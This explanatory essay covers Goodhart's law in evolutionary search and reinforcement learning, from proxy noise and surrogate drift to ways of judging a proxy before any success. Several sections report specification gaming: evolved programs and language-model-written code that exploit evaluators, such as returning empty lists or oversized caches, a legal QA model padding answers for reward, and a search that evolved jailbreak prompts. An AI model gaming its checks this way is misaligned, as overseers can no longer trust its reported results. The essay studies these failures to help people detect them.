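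Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward starts to fall. The rule doesn't help a search in which every policy has failed, because even the best policy found so far has a success rate of zero. In their experiments, the true reward was likely to rise at first because most of the proxies contained part of it, and even a poor policy could earn some. A docking policy, by contrast, counts as a failure unless it meets every condition at once.

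Goodhart's wording also refers to an observed regularity. If no craft has docked during a search, nobody has seen closest approach and docking vary together in that search. The designer has only assumed that they do, and the assumption may have been wrong from the first generation.

The familiar curve may still exist but go unobserved, because a child's chance of docking can rise, peak and fall while staying too small to produce a single success.

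### The measure as the goal plus an error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied when selection on a proxy stops helping. They write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error. For docking, $G$ cannot be success itself while every policy fails, but it could be a policy's average performance over all starting positions or the chance that its children dock.

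Suppose that $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed, that the true values have a variance of 1 and that the noise has a variance of 3. Real differences then account for a quarter of the variance in scores, so on average they account for a quarter of any candidate's lead:

$$\mathrm{E}(G \mid M = 4) = \frac{1}{1+3}\times 4 = 1.$$

Here a score of 4 means 4 points above the average score. A candidate with that score is expected to be only 1 point better than average, and the other 3 points are luck. If the search bred from such candidates, their children would also start about 1 point above average, apart from mutation.

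Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian estimate, which allows for the noise, removes the disappointment but does not always improve the choice. When the true values and errors are normally distributed, it shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In another example, the true value has a variance of 1 and the error is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A raw score of 9 then almost certainly means a true value of −1, and a raw score of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2. The Bayesian estimate therefore correctly ranks the second candidate higher, despite its lower raw score. The designer must know how the errors are distributed to compute this estimate.

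El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the effect of very strong selection depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. To see why, suppose half the policies have a true value of 1 and half have 0, and add an independent error to each. The table shows the share of selected policies whose true value is 1. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1.

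| Share of policies kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 73% | 88% |
| 10% | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| 1% | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 73% | 57% |

A bad policy needs an error 1 point larger than a good policy does to pass the same cut-off $m$. With a normal error, that extra point becomes less likely as the cut-off rises, so stricter selection keeps increasing the share of good policies among those selected. With an exponential error, a good policy is always $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to pass as a bad one, so stricter selection doesn't increase that share. With the power-law error, a good policy is $(m/(m-1))^3$ times as likely to pass, and this ratio approaches 1 as the cut-off rises because almost every policy that passes a very high cut-off does so through a huge error.

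El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. They found the strong form when the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law strong only if the goal falls to its lowest possible value, so the last column would count as weak under their definition. They call the normal case benign because the goal keeps improving even as its correlation with the measure among the top scorers fades to zero.

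El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how narrowly to select when errors are thick-tailed. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. A genetic algorithm that breeds from 20 policies in 1,000 would need a correlation of about 0.9998. If the errors were normally distributed, the same algorithm could select this narrowly without harm in any single generation.

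Demski and Garrabrant describe a related safeguard, quantilization, which doesn't require the designer to know the shape of the error. The designer starts from a trusted distribution of candidates, in which the average error is at most $c$, and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. Their average overestimate is then at most $c/f$, because in the worst case all of the error lies in that fraction. If the average error is 1 m, picking from the top 2% limits the average overestimate to 50 m. In an evolutionary search, the guarantee would cover at most the generation drawn from the trusted distribution, because selection changes the distribution for later generations.

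### Errors that depend on the goal

An error that is independent of true value can make selection useless but not worse than picking at random, because a policy with a higher true value always has at least as good a chance of passing the cut-off. In the table, the power-law column falls towards 50%, the share in the whole population, but never below it.

Selection does worse than chance only if the error tends to be larger for worse policies. For normal variables, Majka and El-Mhamdi show what determines the outcome. If $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ the covariance between them, the expected goal at a high score is proportional to

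$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0$, the factor is a quarter, as before. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, it is minus a quarter, so a candidate that scores 4 points above average is expected to be 1 point below average on the true goal. The tails are as thin as before, so thin tails don't prevent this. Majka and El-Mhamdi avoid this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the factor positive.

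In the goal-plus-error model, this negative factor corresponds to deception. If closest approach favours fast craft because they fly straight past the target, the measure's error is largest for the policies least able to dock. The measure is negatively correlated with the goal from the start, so there is no early improvement for the designer to preserve.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a thick-tailed example in which large errors mostly occur when the true value is small. The average true value in the population is 1. Among candidates that score above 30, it is about 1/900 with one error distribution and about 1/27,000 with a thinner-tailed one. The thinner tail does more damage here, although a thicker tail does more when the error is independent of the true value. A designer therefore needs to know which policies benefit from a proxy's errors, as well as the size and shape of those errors.

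### Selecting the luckiest

These calculations cover one round of selection. Over many generations, noise can make strong selection counterproductive even when its tails are thin. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, showed this with a simple model of a population of $N$ individuals:

1. Each individual has an inherited value, its genotype.
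2. Its score is the genotype plus fresh random noise.
3. The $K$ individuals with the highest scores become parents, with $N/K$ children each.
4. Each child inherits its parent's genotype plus a random mutation.

Parents are selected by their scores, but they pass on only their genotypes. Talyigás and colleagues simulated populations of 100,000 and found that selecting fewer parents made the average genotype value rise faster, but only down to a threshold. Reducing the number of parents further slowed adaptation.

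They call selection below the threshold "selection of the fittest" and selection above it "selection of the luckiest." When selection is moderate, the score needed to become a parent is lower than the true value of the best genotypes in the population, so individuals with those genotypes get through without unusual luck. When selection is too strong, the required score is higher than the true value of any genotype, so an individual can become a parent only with a large boost from noise. The few individuals with the best genotypes mostly have ordinary luck and don't become parents. Individuals with slightly worse genotypes are more numerous, so some of them are lucky enough to pass. In the limit of a very large population, the best genotype is never among the parents.

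For noise and mutations that follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, Talyigás and colleagues derived a formula for the threshold. If the noise is $k$ times as large as a typical mutation, and $k$ is a whole number, it simplifies to

$$K = N^{(k-1)/(k+1)}.$$

In a population of 1,000, this gives:

| Noise relative to mutation | Number of parents at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 |
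| 3 times | 32 |
| 5 times | 100 |
| 10 times | 285 |

A genetic algorithm that breeds from 20 of 1,000 policies would be on the safe side of the threshold if noise were twice the size of a mutation, but not if it were three times the size. These numbers are a rough guide, because the formula describes infinitely large populations, and real populations approach its predictions very slowly as they grow. If the noise is no larger than the mutations, the threshold disappears, and breeding from a small, fixed number of parents gives the fastest adaptation. Averaging each score over nine episodes would reduce noise from three times the size of a mutation to the same size, but evaluation would take nine times as much compute.

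Selecting the luckiest individuals also reduces diversity. Talyigás and colleagues estimate that, in that regime, two randomly chosen individuals share an ancestor about $k$ generations back. With noise three times the size of a mutation, nearly the whole population would descend from a single individual within a few generations. This could hurt a search that needs to keep several approaches until one works.

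With exponential errors, one round of narrower selection never lowers the expected quality of the parents. The harm appears over later generations, because long-term progress depends on the rare individuals at the front of the population, and strong selection on noisy scores loses them.

Noise of this kind delays success but does not drive the search away from it. In the model, the average genotype still rises on the wrong side of the threshold, but more slowly. The model assumes that mutations are as likely to help as to harm. Most mutations of a good controller probably do harm, so a real search may have less progress to lose to noise.

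### Drifting out of range

Selection also moves the population into regions where nobody has checked the proxy. The risk is especially clear with a surrogate model, a learned predictor that replaces a more resource-intensive evaluation. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on variants close to natural green fluorescent protein, froze it and used it to guide a search over a much wider range of sequences. As the selected sequences moved away from the training data, the surrogate's score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

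This is extremal Goodhart, and selection makes the extreme cases common. A surrogate overrates some unfamiliar sequences and underrates others, but the search keeps the overrated ones and discards the underrated ones. Each generation then starts from the previous generation's overrated sequences. Liu and colleagues propose a method that keeps updating its evaluators with real results during the search.

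A proxy can also be reliable for one kind of change and misleading for another. *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (Nian, Jiang et al., 2026) evolved programs for a search engine in which a language model answers each query by generating the code of a relevant document. Testing a program properly meant training a billion-parameter model, which took five hours. The proxy used a model with about a million parameters, which took 20 minutes to train. Both scores measure how many of the relevant documents appear in the top 100 results.

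The first check of the proxy used 21 programs that assigned codes to documents in different ways. The proxy ranked these programs in nearly the same order as the large model did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The table shows what happened when the search could change other parts of the system.

| What the search could change | Proxy score | Score with the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting system) | 52.3% | 85.8% |
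| Document codes | 61.5% | 87.4% |
| Document codes and the handling of duplicates | 64.4% | 90.6% |
| The model's training objective | 53.8% | 84.5% |
| The whole system, including the objective | 62.9% | 76.1% |

Nian and colleagues evaluated five programs from searches that could change the training objective. All five improved the proxy score but made the large model worse than the starting system. Programs with higher proxy scores tended to have lower real scores (rank correlation −0.80), though five programs are too few to establish a trend. The searches also had different starting points and budgets, so the table is not a controlled comparison.

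The program that rewrote the whole system scored slightly higher on the proxy than the one that changed only the document codes, but it did 11 percentage points worse with the large model, so the proxy score alone would not have revealed the problem. Nian and colleagues' explanation is that the small and large models have to learn the same document codes, so codes that are easier for the small model tend to be easier for the large one. A training objective tuned to a tiny model, however, may not suit one a thousand times larger.

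They had also considered a proxy that required less computation, the share of documents that end up with the same code as another document. Across the 21 programs, those with fewer of these collisions tended to get better results (rank correlation −0.855). They still rejected it as a fitness function, because a program could avoid most collisions by assigning codes at random, which would give the model no information about the documents. The correlation held among programs designed to group similar documents, and selecting for fewer collisions would have removed the pressure to group them.

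### A flat curve that hid a collapse

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions. They used reinforcement learning, not evolution, and compared several answers to the same question. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. During training, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Whether a true reward near zero means the model never succeeded depends on the reward's scale.

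The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, so an average near zero could mean either that right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out or that the model had mostly stopped answering. The model went from the first case to the second during training. On 320 test questions, it answered 90% before training and got 50% of all questions right, for an average true reward of 0.10. After training, it gave a usable answer to only 11% and got 7% of all questions right, for an average of about 0.03.

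Length seems to have been the cause. The model could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), but the proxy kept rewarding length past that limit. Responses grew until they reached the limit and left no room for the final answer, which had to come last. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 questions.

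A plain success rate would have shown a fall from 50% to 7%, but the model's signed score was almost the same as that of a model that had never improved.

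## Policies and programs that satisfy the score without doing the task

The proxy rewarded length, so the legal model's answers grew until they left no room for a verdict. Evolutionary searches produce similar exploits, which are behaviours that earn a high score without doing the task. These exploits can spread without being sought, because selection favours high scorers regardless of how they earned their scores.

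Exploits often appear early because they are simpler than real solutions. Suppose one mutant in 1,000 exploits a loophole and one in a million does the task. With 1,000 children per generation, the first generation has a 63% chance of including an exploit, while a real solution takes about 1,000 generations on average. The exploit comes first 99.9% of the time, and its descendants may have filled the population by the time a real solution appears.

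*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the people who ran the experiments, includes a harmless example of a search finding a behaviour because many settings produce it. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between light sensors and wheels in small robots that had to drive towards a lamp. They expected the textbook design, which steers with slight turns to either side, but many of the robots spun their way to the lamp instead. Far more connection settings produced spinning than delicate steering. The spinning robots did reach the lamp, but a search is also more likely to find a loophole that takes up a large part of the search space.

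### Falling creatures and overflowing brakes

In one anecdote from the collection, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together in 1994, hoping they would develop limbs or crawl like snakes. Fitness was each creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which was fast enough to score well. Some also somersaulted to keep moving. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to collapse before its movement counted.

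Peter Krcah tried to evolve virtual creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. He then scored creatures by how high their lowest block rose above the ground, and some seemed to jump nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air and gave them a high score without a jump.

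In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These programs braked with a force too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded a force of zero. The fault was in the simulator, so checking whether the score described a good landing would not have revealed it.

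The stories in Lehman and colleagues' 2020 collection, published in *Artificial Life*, cannot show how often exploits occur. The organisers asked researchers for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, and some of the 32 describe legitimate solutions. Nobody counted the experiments that produced no surprises. Lehman and colleagues think mistaken fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in the field, and they suggest a survey to find out how common such surprises are.

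### When a language model writes the mutations

In some recent searches, a language model supplies the mutations. The system gives the model a high-scoring program, prompts it for an improved version, then runs and scores the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, and OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart. Because the model can rewrite the program's logic, the search can reach exploits that it could not reach by adding random noise to a network's weights.

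In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that save memory in language models. A model that reads a long text stores data about every token in a cache, and an eviction policy decides which entries to keep. Each program returned a list of positions to keep, and its fitness depended on how well the model then answered questions about the text.

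In one run, a mutation removed the code that cut the list of positions to the permitted length. The program then returned every position, so the model kept its whole cache and the program got an artificially high score. The score was based on the assumption that the program would discard entries, but nothing checked that it did. Real improvements were much harder to find, and the final run of the search that produced the published policy raised the test score only from about 91.2 to 91.4.

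Poudel and colleagues responded by tightening the rules for output. A program that selects individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number of distinct positions, all within the text. A program that returns anything else is treated as invalid rather than as a low-quality policy. The rule is looser for programs that keep whole chunks of text, because the number of tokens they keep depends on how they select chunks.

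In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them said in an interview that the system had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but a Python object can define its own length, so an evaluator that checks this length may run code that the candidate supplied. The mathematician did not say in that remark what the problem was or how much the trick gained.

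Before each experiment, a second language model checked the mathematicians' set-up for known kinds of loophole. Bäuerle and colleagues found this useful, but exploits remained common. One user said runs that seemed to be going well often turned out to be cheating.

Strange code is not always an exploit, however. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes. These are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search evaluated about 2,500 designs. Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was one of their prompts, which asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. A program from the end of the run still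 had a lower weighted error on separate test data (2.53%) than one from earlier in the run (2.87%) or the starting design (3.53%).

The same team did find an exploit in another experiment, in which AlphaEvolve evolved prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. Some early runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so these prompts scored well. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem.

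In an older case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, a system called GenProg evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a version that passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

### How often it happens

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report some of the rates missing from the anecdotes. They examined three search methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination, and checked whether the best program from each run had done the task.

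| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling 300 transactions | a schedule with only 3 of them | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a data broadcast | a plan that sent nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a data broadcast | a plan that misreported its own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Running a language-model server | a server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
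| Packing circles in a square | no exploits | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | no exploits | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the two geometry tasks checked the output themselves, which probably explains the zeros. The rates also depend on which model writes the programs. The table is for GPT-5 mini, but when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the programs, all 118 of the best transaction schedules that Oved and colleagues checked were complete.

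Even a rate of 3 in 120 can distort reported results, because researchers usually run a search many times and report the best result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit that beats every program that does the task, the best of 40 runs is an exploit 64% of the time. This happened with the transaction schedules. One method's best program appeared to score 5.06 times as high as the best program that the language model had written without evolution, but the ratio fell to 1.02 after Oved and colleagues removed the exploits.

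### How one inflated score takes over

An exploit that enters the parent pool affects every later generation. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of the search nearly meaningless. This could happen in their own system, Vesper, which divides the population into five islands of at most five programs each. For 70% of new programs, Vesper draws the parent from the top 20% of an island, which is a single program when the island is full.

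The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best valid packing scored about 2.636, while some exploits scored above ten billion. A program with such a score ranks first on its island and stays there, because no valid packing can score as high. If its children inherit the exploit, they soon fill the island's other four places.

Vesper's five islands form a ring, and after every 50 programs it copies the best programs on each island to the neighbouring islands. If it copies in both directions, an exploit can become the top-scoring program on all five islands after two rounds of copying. Runs with the stronger of the two models tested averaged between 338 and 742 programs, so an exploit could spread this far well before a run ended.

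In the worst transaction-scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, written in different code. More than a third of the programs in the run got the same score as the exploit.

Although an evolution strategy has no parent pool, a single perturbation with an enormous score still largely determines the next step, just as a lone success would. Using ranks instead of raw scores, as Salimans and colleagues did, limits the influence of any single score.

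### Keeping exploits out of the parent pool

After the evaluator scores a program, Vesper has a separate language-model agent read the code and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. A program that the agent flags as an exploit cannot become a parent, whatever its score.

Ishibashi and colleagues ran the search with and without this check, using two models to write the programs. In some runs, the model could also look up the results of earlier attempts. Each row of the table covers two runs with the check and two without it. After the runs without the check, the researchers discarded any score above 3.

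| Model writing the programs | Could look up earlier attempts | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The paper concludes that the check helped the stronger model, but in every row the best valid score without the check matched or beat the best with it. The task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since several settings reached or slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's published score of 2.6358 and had little room to improve.

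For the weaker model, they suggest that the check used part of the token budget, leaving room to try fewer programs. But the checked runs produced 87 and 101 programs on average, compared with 90 and 110, so the search was only slightly smaller. With two runs per setting, the difference could be due to chance.

They also conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Their evidence comes from two models, and the weaker one did all the flagging. They do not report how often it wrongly flagged a legitimate program or missed an exploit. Still, among the unchecked runs, only the stronger model's contained impossible scores, so the difference was not just an artefact of the flagging.

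A check can also be ordinary code. Oved and colleagues reran suspect programs and counted how many transactions each one scheduled. They only had to check programs that scored higher than the best legitimate program so far, which meant about six checks per run instead of 200. They ran these checks after the searches had ended, and in three runs every high-scoring program was the exploit. They had to drop those runs because checking afterwards cannot recover the legitimate programs that a search would have produced from better parents.

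Rerunning a program does not always expose a false result. Some broadcast plans reported false costs, and repeating the calculation gave the same figures. Oved and colleagues found the errors only by comparing the network described in each plan with the one the program had been given.

Some designers prevent exploits by limiting what a program can change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a work on systems research, reports that letting a model rewrite whole files made exploits more frequent and more subtle than restricting it to small edits. In *Progress over Points* (2025), the evaluator scores programs that train a language model. It supplies its own data and formula for the trained model's error, overriding any version in the program.

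When a check helps decide which programs breed, selection also favors programs that can pass it. Charles Ofria saw this in an experiment with self-copying computer programs, another of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes. To keep the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

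Ofria then varied the inputs, but programs evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only part of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. Programs could also evolve to pass Vesper's check, since it leaves only the exploits that its second agent fails to recognise.

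### Evolution strategies compared with reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models with ES, argue that the method is less prone to exploits than reinforcement learning. They tested this with a reward that practically invited one. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers, using questions with a known shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", for example, it was "Red". If $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ is the shortest correct one, the reward was

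$$R = -\,\big|\,\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{len}(s)\,\big|.$$

Only length counted, so any three characters earned as much as "Red". This made the reward a misspecified proxy for a short, correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. They tested GRPO with four penalty strengths, from zero to 0.0464, and ES with two settings, both without a penalty. They ran each setting four times for 1,000 iterations.

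With a penalty of zero or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES never produced such strings, although it earned similar rewards. Its average drift was also lower, at 0.27 in one setting and 0.81 in the other, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues left the exploiting GRPO runs out of their averages and did not say how many there were, so the rate of exploitation for GRPO can't be calculated from the experiment. The main comparison included eight ES runs. If ES had a 30% chance of producing an exploit in each run, all eight would still be clean about 6% of the time.

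Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO and ES introduce randomness at different points. GRPO samples each token during training, so it may produce a meaningless symbol by chance, receive a high reward and make that symbol more likely. ES adds noise to the parameters once, and each perturbed model then always picks its most likely token.

Their other explanation is that ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of parameters instead of a single point. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the objective as

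$$\max_\theta\; \mathrm{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

Evolution strategies (ES) search for parameters that score well on average after random noise of size $\sigma$ is added. Suppose an exploit scores 1, a genuine solution scores 0.9, and a model that loses either behaviour scores 0.2. If the exploit still works after 10% of perturbations and the genuine solution still works after 95%, their average scores are 0.28 and 0.865. ES then favours the genuine solution, even though it scores lower without noise.

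If the exploit also survives 95% of perturbations, its average is 0.96 and ES favours it. Averaging over the neighbourhood therefore protects only against fragile exploits. Qiu and colleagues assume that exploits are usually fragile, but they did not measure how well the meaningless answers survived noise. They call their broader explanation, that parameter noise smooths a jagged reward, a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

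Some exploits are robust enough for an ES to find. An ES produced the simulated robots that stood still to collect a bonus for staying upright. Lehman and colleagues also describe how researchers at the University of Freiburg used a simple ES to train a network to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The network found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without advancing the game to the next one. The platforms then blinked and the score kept rising, which took the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million points.

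For docking, the neighbourhood effect could favour the wrong policy. A small change to a fast fly-by probably produces another fast fly-by with nearly the same closest approach, but a policy that brakes to 0.2 m/s at the right place may depend on much more precise settings.

Later comparisons of ES and GRPO provide only indirect evidence about the claim. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) turned off GRPO's drift penalty, as in the setting that had produced meaningless answers, and found that the two methods reached similar accuracy but changed the model in different ways. Similar accuracy does not show how either method would respond to a flawed reward.

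*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with ES can make a model lose earlier abilities. It criticises Qiu and colleagues for not analysing this thoroughly and for relying mostly on one dataset. They treated low drift as a sign that the model kept its earlier abilities, but measured it on further short-answer questions, where a loss of other abilities might not appear.

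## Judging a proxy before the first success

A designer would normally test a proxy by checking whether policies with better scores succeed more often. The usual measure is the correlation between the score $F$ and success $z$,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,z)}{s_F\,s_z},$$

where $s_F$ and $s_z$ are the two standard deviations. If every policy fails, $z$ is always 0, so the covariance and $s_z$ are both zero and the correlation is undefined. Another thousand failures would not change this. The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as near misses or controllers that already work.

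### What zero successes establish

Failures do limit how high the true success rate can be. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent episode fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate |
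|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 75,000 | 0.004% |

Suppose one policy docks in 2% of episodes and another in 0.1%. If each runs for 50 episodes, the chance that neither ever docks is about one in three. The designer then cannot tell which is the better parent, although the first docks 20 times as often.

The formula assumes independent episodes. If a policy always acts the same way and starts from the same place, 50 runs give no more information than one. If each of 1,000 episodes comes from a different policy, the limit applies only to the policies' average success rate. One of those policies could have a 50% chance of docking and still have failed its only attempt.

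Sometimes every policy fails because the task is impossible. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model generate 500 simulated websites for training web agents, then searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task. They found one for only 48.6% of the tasks. One task was to order a computer mouse, and it counted as complete once the order's status was "placed", but no button on the site could set that status. Repairs raised this share to 94.8%. Finding a solution proves that a task is possible, but a search of limited length can miss long solutions, so a task with no solution found may still be possible.

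### Fitness-distance correlation

If a solution is already known, distance to it can stand in for success. In *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* (1995), Jones and Forrest proposed sampling candidates and correlating each one's fitness with its distance to the nearest optimal solution. When higher fitness is better, a correlation near −1 means that fitness rises towards the solution, and one near +1 means that it rises away from it. If the correlation is near zero, fitness gives little guidance.

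For the five-bit trap, the correlation between score and distance from success is +0.59 over all 32 strings. Without the one successful string it is +1, because every failure's score is one less than its distance from success. If the score were the number of ones, the correlation would be −1.

Jones and Forrest found that the measure predicted a genetic algorithm's performance in many cases. It correctly indicated that some problems that are deceptive in Goldberg's sense were easy and that some non-deceptive ones were hard.

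However, the test needs a known solution, so a designer with no working docking controller cannot use it. Distance is also hard to define for neural networks. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but can move it a long way in parameter space, so a perfect controller could be far from the known one.

Fitness distance correlation can also be wrong when the solution is known. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) gives a counterexample in which fitness falls with the number of switches between 0 and 1 along a string. Fitness has no relationship to the number of bits that differ from the best string, yet a genetic algorithm using only crossover finds the solution easily. For example, 00001111 and 11110000 are each four bits away from all zeros, but joining the first half of one to the second half of the other gives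 all zeros. When Altenberg measured distance in a way that reflected crossover, the correlation did predict that the problem was easy.

A second kind of counterexample has a narrow path to the solution. In one example, the goal is a string of ten ones. Strings whose ones all come before their zeros form the path, and each scores 10 plus its number of ones. All other ten-bit strings score 10 minus their number of ones. A search that flips one bit at a time and keeps improvements always succeeds, because it removes ones until it reaches the path and then adds them back from left to right. The correlation over all 1,024 strings is +0.77, worse than for the trap, because only 11 strings are on the path.

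### Near misses and subgoals

A policy that fails the real test may pass an easier one. In the docking task, the designer can count the craft that reach the 10 m line below 0.8 m/s, then below 0.6 m/s, and so on down to the real limit of 0.2 m/s. These counts need not affect selection. Suppose speeds within the population are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the average falls from 1.0 to 0.6 m/s during a run.

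| Speed limit | Share passing at an average of 1.0 m/s | At 0.8 m/s | At 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 2.3% | 50% | 97.7% |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.003% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 0.4 m/s | practically 0 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 m/s (real limit) | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.003% |

With 1,000 craft per generation, the real success count would probably be zero at all three points, but the strictest limit that at least 2% of craft pass falls from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s. If the craft were speeding up, that limit would rise.

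The result depends on which condition the designer relaxes. With the heavy speed penalty from the earlier docking example, selection favoured a craft that flew at a steady 0.2 m/s and ran out of time 60 m from the target. If the designer enlarged the docking zone but kept the speed limit, that craft would pass with a 60 m zone but never with a smaller one. The success rate on the relaxed test could reach 100% while the policies were still far from passing the real test, so the designer has to keep tightening the threshold to see whether the policies improve to meet it.

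For tasks with several steps, the designer can count the necessary subgoals that a policy has met. Zhang and colleagues score progress as

$$\Psi = \frac{w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_M\phi_M}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_M},$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is its weight. For an online purchase, the conditions include visiting the right product, having it in the cart and placing the order.

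An average over the population can hide conflicts between subgoals. If half the docking policies reach the zone too fast and the other half stay slow but never arrive, each condition has a 50% pass rate but no policy meets both. The designer should therefore also count the policies that meet the conditions together. Lehman and Stanley raise a more basic difficulty, which is that the intermediate steps toward an ambitious goal may be impossible to identify in advance. A condition that only seems necessary would count against a policy that had found another way to the goal.

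### Testing the offspring of high scorers

A more direct test estimates the chance that a policy's mutants succeed, since that chance determines whether selecting on the proxy helps. The designer takes some policies that score high on the proxy and some chosen at random, makes equal numbers of mutants from each group, and runs all the mutants on the real task. If the high scorers' mutants succeed more often, selecting on the proxy gives better parents than selecting at random.

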